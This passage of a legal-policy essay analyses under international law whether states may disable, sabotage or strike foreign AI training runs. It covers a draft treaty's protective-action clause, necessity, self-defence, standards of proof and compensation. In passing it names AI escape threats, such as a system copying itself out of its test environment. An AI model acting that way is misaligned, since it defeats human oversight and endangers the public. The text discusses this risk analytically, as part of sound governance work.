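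The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the acting state must first try other means, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the work through cyber operations, seize chips, or use military force to disable or destroy hardware. It must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a broad exception. It may not use the operation to take territory, change a government or extract resources.

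As soon as security allows, the acting state must publish a statement explaining the purpose of its action, what it is targeting and when it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target state has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or the acting state decides that the threat has passed. The other parties promise not to respond with reprisals or sanctions, and not to treat an action that meets these conditions as aggression.

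The Executive Council then reviews the action. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can restrict the acting state's AI work, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. In the book's version of *Article XII*, the Council also reports to a conference of all the parties. But while the United States and China are the only members of a Council that decides by consensus, the United States could block any condemnation of its own strike, as it can with its veto in the UN Security Council.

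A single party can decide that the evidence shows an emergency and act without prior approval, and its decision is reviewed only afterwards. Gareth Evans objected to the Bush doctrine because it too made one party the sole judge of the threat.

### Why make the clause explicit?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave this implicit, as similar agreements often do. They spell it out partly because their scheme depends on deterrence, which they think works better when governments know what to expect. A written clause can also specify when such action is acceptable, which makes it harder to misuse. They assume states will defend themselves regardless of a treaty's terms. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) accordingly presents the draft as a way to avert military conflict, because it gives worried states alternatives such as inspections and a procedure for settling disputes.

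The argument about misuse is good because, if the treaty had no such clause, an alarmed government might bomb a data centre without explaining why or when it would stop. The argument about deterrence conflicts with the ban on threats of unlawful force.

The precedents they cite are weaker than their reasons. Stuxnet, the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors show only that states have done such things, not that they had a right to. They also cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but it gives its powers to the Security Council, not to individual states.

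### Can a state agree in advance to an attack?

Consent can make foreign force lawful. Under Article 20 of the ILC articles, a state that has validly consented to an act cannot complain of it if the act stays within the limits of the consent. A government may therefore invite a foreign army to help it fight insurgents, or to shut down a company it can't control. But a state that joined this agreement would be consenting years in advance to an operation its government would probably oppose when it took place.

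The nearest existing clause is Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the Assembly of heads of state decides to. Opinio Juris' *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018) argues that the members accepted this when they ratified the act, even if they dislike the result.

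Others doubt that ratification is enough, because Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. Amvane thinks that the African Union needs this authorisation in principle but may sometimes act without it. Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022) suggests that the Council could count as having agreed unless it decides otherwise, but says it is not at all certain that the law allows this yet.

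Lawyers also disagree about how long such consent lasts. Olivier Corten and Erika de Wet, another specialist in the law on force, think that even with a treaty clause, the state must consent again just before the intervention. The Institut de Droit International's *Military assistance on request* (2011) likewise requires the host state to make a fresh request for foreign help against riots or terrorism, even if a treaty provides for that help. The state may also withdraw its consent at any time.

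Buchan and Tsagourias (2023) disagree, arguing in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* that a state's consent to a treaty survives a change of government, and that a state which changes its mind can leave by the agreed procedure. They add that requiring fresh consent would make clauses authorising intervention pointless, since a government that commits atrocities would be very unlikely to invite anyone to stop it. This last argument applies well to AI, because a government racing to build superintelligence would not consent to a strike on its laboratory.

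Practice so far gives little support to the idea that a treaty can authorise intervention in advance. In December 2015 the African Union told Burundi to accept a force to protect civilians or face intervention under Article 4(h). Burundi refused, and the Union backed down the next month. In 2023 the West African bloc ECOWAS, which has a similar clause, threatened to use force to restore Niger's elected president after a coup. It never did, and Niger left the bloc in 2025. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the Burundi case may have depended on whether the situation was grave enough, which is possible.

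Even if the argument about the African clauses is right, Article XII goes further. That argument relies partly on Niger having let the organs of ECOWAS decide whether to intervene, whereas Article XII lets any single party decide. Giorgio Gaja, reporting to the International Law Commission in 2006, thought this difference crucial. In the United Nations' *Responsibility of international organizations*, he accepted that a state may consent to a specific intervention, but thought that a general consent letting another state intervene "on its own initiative" would conflict with the peremptory norm against force. He allowed that a regional organisation might be different if its power to use force was part of its members' political integration, but the United States and China are not integrating politically.

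A treaty that lets each party act alone can be used to justify a disputed invasion, as happened in Cyprus. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence in a 1960 treaty, and each reserved the right to take action by itself if they could not agree on a joint response. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in July 1974 after a coup, and lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops are still on the island. Article XII of the draft AI treaty at least forbids permanent occupation.

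The clause would be easier to defend if the Executive Council had to approve an action first. But with two members deciding by consensus, either could block a strike on itself, and if the accused state lost its vote, the accuser would decide alone. The Council would resemble the African Union's Assembly only if it had more members and the accused state could not vote.

The promise not to retaliate is also limited to actions that meet Article XII's conditions. A target state that denied doing any forbidden training would say that the strike did not meet those conditions, and would claim its full right of self-defence.

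### States outside the agreement

Consent cannot justify a strike on a state that never joined the treaty. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty imposes no obligation on an outside state unless that state expressly accepts it in writing.

Scher and colleagues nevertheless apply Article XII to non-parties, including states that have left the agreement. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. That duty is valid because the state accepted it when it joined, but the state's consent to the use of force ends when it leaves. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the United Nations imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, although North Korea had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under its own powers,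 so they do not show that a treaty can bind a state that has left it.

The parties could still make it hard for outsiders to build advanced AI. The book's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would deny them AI chips and the capacity to make more. Such export controls are lawful unless a state has promised not to use them.

The rule might one day bind states outside the treaty, because a treaty rule can become customary law, as Article 38 of the Vienna Convention recognises. If nearly every state joined, their shared statement that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence would be strong evidence of how they read Article 51. China's signature would matter a great deal, since China has long read that article restrictively. But a state determined to build superintelligence would object from the start, and its objection would carry considerable weight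 because the rule would affect it most.

Until then, a strike on a non-party would have to be justified as self-defence, just as it would without Article XII. If self-defence would not justify the strike, adopting the clause might itself be an unlawful threat. Buchan and Tsagourias apply the same reasoning to the ECOWAS ultimatum to Niger, which they consider lawful only if the threatened intervention would have been lawful.

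### The Charter comes first

A member's obligations under the UN Charter prevail over its obligations under any other agreement (Article 103). A party to the draft would therefore still have to obey the Charter's ban on force in Article 2(4), whatever the draft's Article XII permitted. If the Security Council ordered sanctions against the acting state, the other parties would have to impose them despite their promise not to.

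If Article XII permits force that a peremptory norm forbids, the whole agreement could be void, including its inspections and its limits on training. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it, and Article 44 does not let them remove the offending clause and keep the rest.

This risk is probably small. Buchan and Tsagourias, who deny that the ban on force is peremptory, know of nobody who has called the African treaties void for this reason. A court would also try to keep the agreement valid by reading Article XII as permitting only what Article 51 already allows, though Article XII would then authorise almost nothing new.

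A better way for the two leading states to reach outsiders would be a treaty committing them both to support a Security Council resolution authorising force against a third state that was building superintelligence. Britain, France or Russia could still veto the resolution. If it passed, it would supply the authority that a treaty cannot, and under Article 103 any obligations it imposed would prevail over those in other treaties. The draft only lists an appeal to the Council as one of several steps to try before using force.

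### What could a treaty do without force?

A treaty would make much training unlawful. If a state has agreed to keep training runs below 10^24 operations, a larger run is a breach, and an injured party could respond with countermeasures short of force, possibly including remote disabling.

A treaty could also settle in advance some of the facts that a plea of necessity depends on. The parties to the draft "recognize" that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten them all, so a member could hardly deny later that the danger was grave, but it could still deny that a particular run was dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so a run slightly above the limit would be proof of a breach but not of a grave and imminent peril. To support a later plea of necessity, drafters could add a separate threshold based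 on test results, such as a system copying itself out of its test environment.

Inspectors could provide those results. Under the draft, a developer planning a monitored run must report its code, data and expected computing power. The technical body can ask for model data at set points in the run, and can pause the run if it finds the results alarming. If a party suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host state must give access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Both the accusing state and the accused state approve the inspectors.

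A court would probably take such a report seriously. In *Congo v. Uganda*, the International Court of Justice was cautious about material from a single source and preferred evidence that people with direct knowledge had recorded at the time. A joint report from inside the data centre would meet that standard much better than the acting state's own intelligence. The report would not bind the court, and a reassuring one would weaken the acting state's case.

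The main weakness of the draft by Scher and colleagues is that its Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either leading state could block one on its own territory. The draft models its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council members vote to stop it. The draft would be stronger if it also copied that rule.

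States could also agree to let one another switch off chips. Advance consent to a shutdown that damages nothing is much easier to defend than advance consent to force, because no peremptory norm forbids such a shutdown and the Institut's rule requiring fresh requests concerns troops. A state that stayed within the limits of that consent would not need to plead necessity or self-defence.

Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do this, though their draft includes neither. The United States and China could install killswitches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's. Alternatively, manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that the chips would stop working unless several states kept renewing their approval.

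These designs differ legally when a state leaves the agreement. A government that used a killswitch after the other state had withdrawn would be acting without that state's consent, and would have to justify its action as necessity or as a countermeasure. With a lock, the government would only have to stop renewing its approval, which would breach nothing unless it had promised to continue, so locks are legally safer.

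Either design would give a rival power over computers that a country's economy depends on, and the rival could use it in a trade dispute as easily as in an AI emergency. States might accept a narrower arrangement, in which a party could stop only the chips assigned to one training run, for a fixed period, after inspectors had reported a danger. A party that went beyond those limits could no longer rely on consent to justify its action.

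The acting state might then want to plead necessity, but a treaty can rule out that plea, even by implication. The draft gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before they acted. If a party disabled a data centre without using this procedure, the target state could argue that the parties had already agreed how to handle emergencies and had thereby excluded the plea of necessity under Article 25. Even if the plea were still available, the acting state would struggle to show that it had no other option. The draft's articles on disputes and protective actions do not mention necessity, so the drafters should add a sentence that either preserves the plea or excludes it.

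## How would the law apply to one training run, and what would the acting state owe?

The following case is invented. A company in the target state has begun a training run that will finish in 90 days. The acting state's experts estimate a 10 per cent chance that the finished system will escape human control and cause mass death. The company only wants to sell the system, and its government thinks the run is safe. The two governments are still discussing the run. They have never fought each other and have signed no treaty on AI. The acting state's own frontier laboratories are training similar systems.

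The acting state has prepared three operations. In the first, a signal would stop the run's 100,000 chips for 30 days without damaging them or affecting other users of the data centre. In the second, malicious code would turn off the cooling until most of the chips burned out. In the third, missiles would destroy the building at night, when few people are inside.

| Operation | Plea of necessity | Self-defence |
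|---|---|---|
| Remote disabling | Available, but probably fails: the peril is not well enough established, talks are still open, and the acting state helped to create the danger | Fails: nobody is planning an attack |
| Damaging sabotage | Almost certainly unavailable, because the operation is a use of force | Fails for the same reason |
| Strike | Almost certainly unavailable, because the operation is a use of force | Fails for the same reason |

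The acting state's estimate is better evidence than Evan Hubinger's, because it concerns one run instead of ten years of AI development. But the experts work for the government that wants to act, so a tribunal would ask how they reached their figure and whether anyone outside that government agreed. Even if the tribunal accepted the figure, the catastrophe would be unlikely, and the Hungarian judgment gives little help to a state that fears an unlikely event.

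All three operations are probably unlawful, but the target state's lawful responses to them differ. It could answer remote disabling with countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, but not with force. A strike would probably give it the right to use force in self-defence. Damaging sabotage might also give it that right, since some of the Tallinn experts thought Stuxnet was an armed attack.

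### Changing one fact at a time

Remote disabling probably fails three of the conditions of necessity here, so correcting one problem helps less than the acting state might hope.

Suppose an international panel that includes scientists from the target state agrees that the run will almost certainly end in catastrophe. The acting state would then have established its peril, even by the standard that Hungary failed to meet. But it would still have 90 days to negotiate, and the panel's finding would give the target government a very good reason to stop the run itself. The acting state's own laboratories would also still count against it, unless the court took the narrower view that the situation of necessity is limited to this one run. On that view, a plea of necessity for disabling the run remotely would be arguable, and would get stronger with each week of talks that produced no result.

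The panel's finding does not change the results for damaging sabotage or a strike, because proof of a coming accident does not make anyone an attacker. This is the hardest result to accept, since a strike might save billions of people and still be unlawful. Other governments might well decline to condemn it, as they did when Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*. They might also find it hard to refuse Security Council authorisation, which would make the strike lawful.

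If the talks have failed but nothing else has changed, the acting state can more easily show that it had no other way to protect itself. But it still has only its own experts' estimate of the danger, so a plea of necessity for remote disabling probably fails. A strike remains unlawful because there is no attacker.

The acting state can't always negotiate until the last day of the run. If its experts think the system could escape up to 20 days before a 90-day run ends, and the shutdown takes a week to carry out, it has to decide by about day 63. A court should judge whether the talks had failed by that date and whether the acting state had told the target government about the deadline, because that government will negotiate more slowly if it thinks it has the full three months.

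Of these changes, only proof of a plan to attack affects self-defence. Suppose the acting state can prove that the target government has decided to use the finished system to disable its nuclear forces. It can now identify a prospective attacker, but with 90 days left and talks still open, force is not yet its last resort. If the talks failed and the deadline approached, the acting state could claim anticipatory self-defence on the last-chance reading of imminence. States that read Article 51 strictly would reject the claim. Even on the last-chance reading, the acting state could not lawfully bomb the building if the signal would stop the chips for long enough.

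If the acting state had no AI programme, the target state could no longer accuse it of helping to create the danger. That alone would not be enough for a plea of necessity to justify remote disabling, and it would make no difference to the case for sabotage or a strike. But if the state also had the panel's finding and had exhausted the talks, its plea for remote disabling would be about as strong as any plea of necessity a state has made.

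### What must the acting state prove?

The leading case on proving self-defence is *Oil Platforms*, which Iran brought against the United States over two naval operations near the end of the Iran–Iraq war. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, near Kuwait's harbour. Three days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* and injured ten sailors, and four days later the navy attacked more platforms. The United States claimed self-defence both times.

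The International Court of Justice (2003) put the burden on the United States to prove that Iran had attacked it. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, only whether the evidence showed that Iran had.

The United States produced satellite pictures of an alleged Iranian launch site, but the Court did not find them clear enough. A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen the missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version did not mention the missile's direction. Shipping and defence publications had blamed Iran, but the judges did not know the basis for those reports. They repeated a warning from the *Nicaragua* case that many reports may come from a single source. About three months before the missile attack, Iran's president had threatened to attack the United States if it did not leave the region. The Court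 held that this did not prove Iran was behind any particular attack.

The evidence about the mine was stronger. Searchers had found other mines moored nearby whose serial numbers matched those on mines aboard an Iranian ship. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both sides in the war had been laying mines.

A government worried about a training run might have satellite photographs of a data centre, a former employee's account of what happened inside and a leader's boast that AI would let his country rule the world. The International Court of Justice found roughly this kind of evidence insufficient in the Oil Platforms case in 2003. The United States had at least suffered real damage in that case, whereas a state acting against a training run would have to prove an attack that had not yet happened.

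The International Court of Justice (2003) never said how convincing the evidence had to be. In a separate opinion, the British judge Rosalyn Higgins thought this omission a serious flaw in a case that depended so heavily on evidence. She considered the evidence about the mine weighty by any standard, and noted that the Court gave it one paragraph and the missile fifteen. In her view, lawyers agree only that a more serious charge requires more confidence in the evidence.

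In *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, Green identifies four standards of proof that international courts have used. The weakest requires only evidence that points towards the claim. The second requires evidence that the claim is more likely than not to be true, the third requires "clear and convincing" evidence that it is substantially more likely than not, and the strictest requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Green infers from the Court's wording that it required clear and convincing evidence in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*, but finds that it switched between standards within the *Congo v. Uganda* judgment. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) recognises only three standards and suggests that phrases such as "fully conclusive evidence" may be variations on them.

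Green prefers the clear and convincing standard for self-defence. He thinks a balance of probabilities is too weak a basis for starting a war, while proof beyond reasonable doubt is too much to ask of a state that has to defend itself. That seems a sensible compromise, and a government planning an operation should assume it will have to meet at least this standard.

In the invented case, the acting state would need clear and convincing evidence that the run carried a 10 per cent risk. If its experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 40 per cent, their average would be weak evidence because the experts disagreed so widely. The state would do better to show how the system behaved in tests and let outside scientists repeat them.

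The acting state might get some help from the 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment. The Court allowed a state injured on another's territory to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because the other state's control of that territory may prevent it from getting direct proof. A target state has similar control over a data centre and its test results. But the Court also said that such evidence must leave no room for reasonable doubt, and the injured state in that case had already suffered harm.

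The case might never reach the Court. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. Iran could sue the United States only under a 1955 commercial treaty, which the United States has since ended. In most cases the acting state would be trying to convince the Security Council, its allies and the public. These audiences have no fixed standard of proof and may care more about their relations with the two states than about the evidence.

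### Secret evidence and the error over Iraq

The best evidence about a training run would probably come from an intercepted message or a spy in the laboratory. If the acting state published test results obtained this way, the target state could work out who had leaked them, and other developers might learn how to build the same dangerous system. The acting state could show the results privately to a few allies, but a court would have to let the target state respond to them.

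The International Court of Justice can ask a government for documents but cannot force it to hand them over. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. A state that bears the burden of proof gains little from this leniency, because the judges cannot rely on evidence they have not seen.

In August 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, saying that a soil sample taken nearby contained an ingredient of nerve gas. It never gave the sample to independent experts, and the Security Council did not act on Sudan's request for an investigation. Green lists the attack among several for which the United States claimed to have "compelling" or "convincing" evidence. Many outsiders came to doubt that the factory had made anything except medicine. The United States faced few consequences for keeping its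 evidence secret, but it never proved its case.

In 2003 the United States showed the Security Council some of its intelligence on Iraq, and that intelligence was wrong. On 5 February the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and defectors' accounts as proof that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons, and said that his conclusions rested on "solid intelligence". His claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came mainly from one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. American intelligence officers had not been able to question him directly before Powell spoke.

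After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of such weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

The Iraq war is the best reason to distrust a government that asks others to accept its secret assessment of a foreign weapons programme, although the war was not a direct test of self-defence. UN inspectors in Iraq before the invasion had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, and their agencies' reports proved more accurate than American and British intelligence. A state that wants others to believe its claims about a training run should therefore try hard to get independent scientists inside the data centre before it acts.

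After the invasion of Iraq, investigators could search the country for the alleged weapons. But if missiles destroy a partly trained AI system and every copy of it, nobody can find out whether it was dangerous. Remote disabling leaves the system intact, so the two governments can let inspectors test it while the training chips are off. This is a strong practical reason to prefer remote disabling, because the tests could show whether the acting state was right about the danger.

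### What if the acting state makes an honest mistake?

If inspectors later find the disabled system harmless, the acting state can still defend its plea of necessity, because the International Law Commission's standard is based on the evidence reasonably available when the state acted. A government would have a fair argument if it had relied on careful tests, even if later tests disproved them, but not if it had relied on a rumour.

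A mistaken claim of self-defence is harder to excuse, and writers disagree about it. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", which suggests that a state acts unlawfully if there was no attack, however reasonable its mistake. The *Oil Platforms* judgment gives this reading some support, because the Court called the requirement of necessity in self-defence "strict and objective".

On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at an American base in Iraq a few hours earlier, and it said the operators had mistaken the aircraft for an incoming missile. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) argues that an airliner's mere presence in Iranian airspace could not make shooting it down necessary. It proposes strict liability for such cases, so that a state would be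 responsible for the mistake even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

States have sometimes been more forgiving. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States claimed self-defence, and several governments, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to accept that a mistake of fact might relieve it of responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

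Marko Milanovic, the lawyer who criticised Israel's 2025 attack on Iran, has tentatively suggested that the law might excuse an honest and reasonable mistake by a defender who has no time to deliberate, the situation Webster described. The Tallinn experts go further and would judge any decision to act in self-defence by whether it was reasonable on the information available at the time.

Milanovic's narrower rule is better suited to AI training. The crew of a warship may have a few minutes to identify an aircraft, while a government with 90 days can question its experts, ask for an inspection and look for evidence that it is wrong. A wider rule would also be hard to enforce against a state that acts before an attack, because once the state has destroyed the system, nobody can disprove its claim that the attack would have happened. Strict liability is harsh on a careful government, but it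 gives that government a good reason to recheck its evidence.

### What must the acting state tell the Security Council?

*Article 51* of the United Nations Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report the measures it has taken to the Security Council "immediately". Green (2015) points out in *The Article 51 reporting requirement for self-defense actions* that the Charter gives no further guidance on how to do this. A report does not make an unlawful attack lawful, but the Court held in the *Nicaragua* case that failure to report may suggest that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence.

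States interpret "immediately" differently. Iran reported its missile attack on the American base the same day, according to *Reporting to the Security Council Pursuant to Article 51* (2020). The American letter about the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani has the same date, 8 January 2020, five days after his death. In 2026 the United States and Israel took ten days to write to the Council about their attack on Iran.

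A government should draft its letter carefully, because other states and judges may hold it to what it wrote. On the day of its second attack on the oil platforms, the United States wrote to the Council that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had recently manufactured the mines. Fifteen years later, the International Court of Justice quoted the letter at length and found no conclusive proof that Iran had laid the mine that hit the ship.

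Article 25 contains no similar duty to report an act of necessity. If the acting state only disabled the chips, it should not cite Article 51, because that would suggest it regarded the shutdown as a use of force. It could still write to the Council to explain what it did, what evidence it had and when it would turn the chips back on.

Covert sabotage makes reporting difficult. A government that destroys a data centre's chips and says nothing has not met its duty to report under Article 51. If someone later proves it was responsible, its silence will count against its claim of self-defence.

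### When does the excuse end?

Necessity excuses a breach only while the peril lasts. Article 27 of the International Law Commission's articles requires the acting state to comply with its obligations again "if and to the extent" that the circumstance no longer exists. The Commission chose those words for cases in which the danger lessens gradually and the state can resume part of its obligations.

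Suppose that in the invented case the company lets inspectors in on the tenth day of the shutdown, and they find that the danger comes from one part of the training method. If the company agrees to remove that part, the acting state must switch the chips back on. If the company refuses but wants to use half the chips for harmless work, the acting state should release that half, as long as inspectors can check how they are used. The acting state cannot use the remaining 20 days to let its own laboratories catch up.

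A right of self-defence also ends once the acting state has averted the attack, even if the Security Council has done nothing.

### Who pays for the damage?

A state that successfully pleads necessity may still owe compensation. Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate others for "any material loss", because the Commission did not think it could say in general terms when a state should pay. It expected the acting state to agree on an amount with the states affected. It reasoned that without the possibility of compensation, a state could protect its own interests at an innocent country's expense.

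Hungary expressly acknowledged, as the International Court of Justice noted, that a state of necessity would not free it from the duty to compensate its partner. If necessity is an excuse for choosing the lesser evil, in Vidmar's sense, it is fair for a government that makes that choice to pay compensation.

If renting each of the 100,000 chips costs $2 an hour, stopping them for 30 days would cost about $144 million (100,000 × $2 × 24 × 30). The company might also claim the profits it lost because a rival released a similar product first. It is unclear whether those profits would count, because the Commission meant "material loss" to be narrower than the damage a state must pay for when it has no excuse.

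If the plea failed, as it probably would on the original facts, the acting state would owe full reparation. It would have to end the shutdown, pay for the financial loss it caused, including any lost profits the target state could prove, and perhaps promise not to do it again. It would owe far more for a strike. If each chip cost $30,000, replacing all 100,000 would cost $3 billion, and the state would also owe compensation for the building and for the families of those killed.

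A state that acted in lawful self-defence would owe the attacker nothing. A third country whose company owned the chips would have a better claim to compensation, but Article 27, which covers both self-defence and necessity, leaves open whether the acting state should pay it.

A state that is entitled to compensation may still not be paid. The Court suggested that Hungary and Slovakia, which were both at fault, could resolve the issue of compensation by dropping their financial claims against each other. The Security Council said that Iraq was entitled to redress for Osirak but never set an amount.

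A government that sincerely invoked necessity could deposit the money with a neutral third party before sending the signal. For a large state, $144 million would be a small price for removing a one-in-ten chance of mass death. The deposit would also be modest evidence of good faith, since a government that only wanted to slow a competitor would have less reason to pay that competitor's costs.
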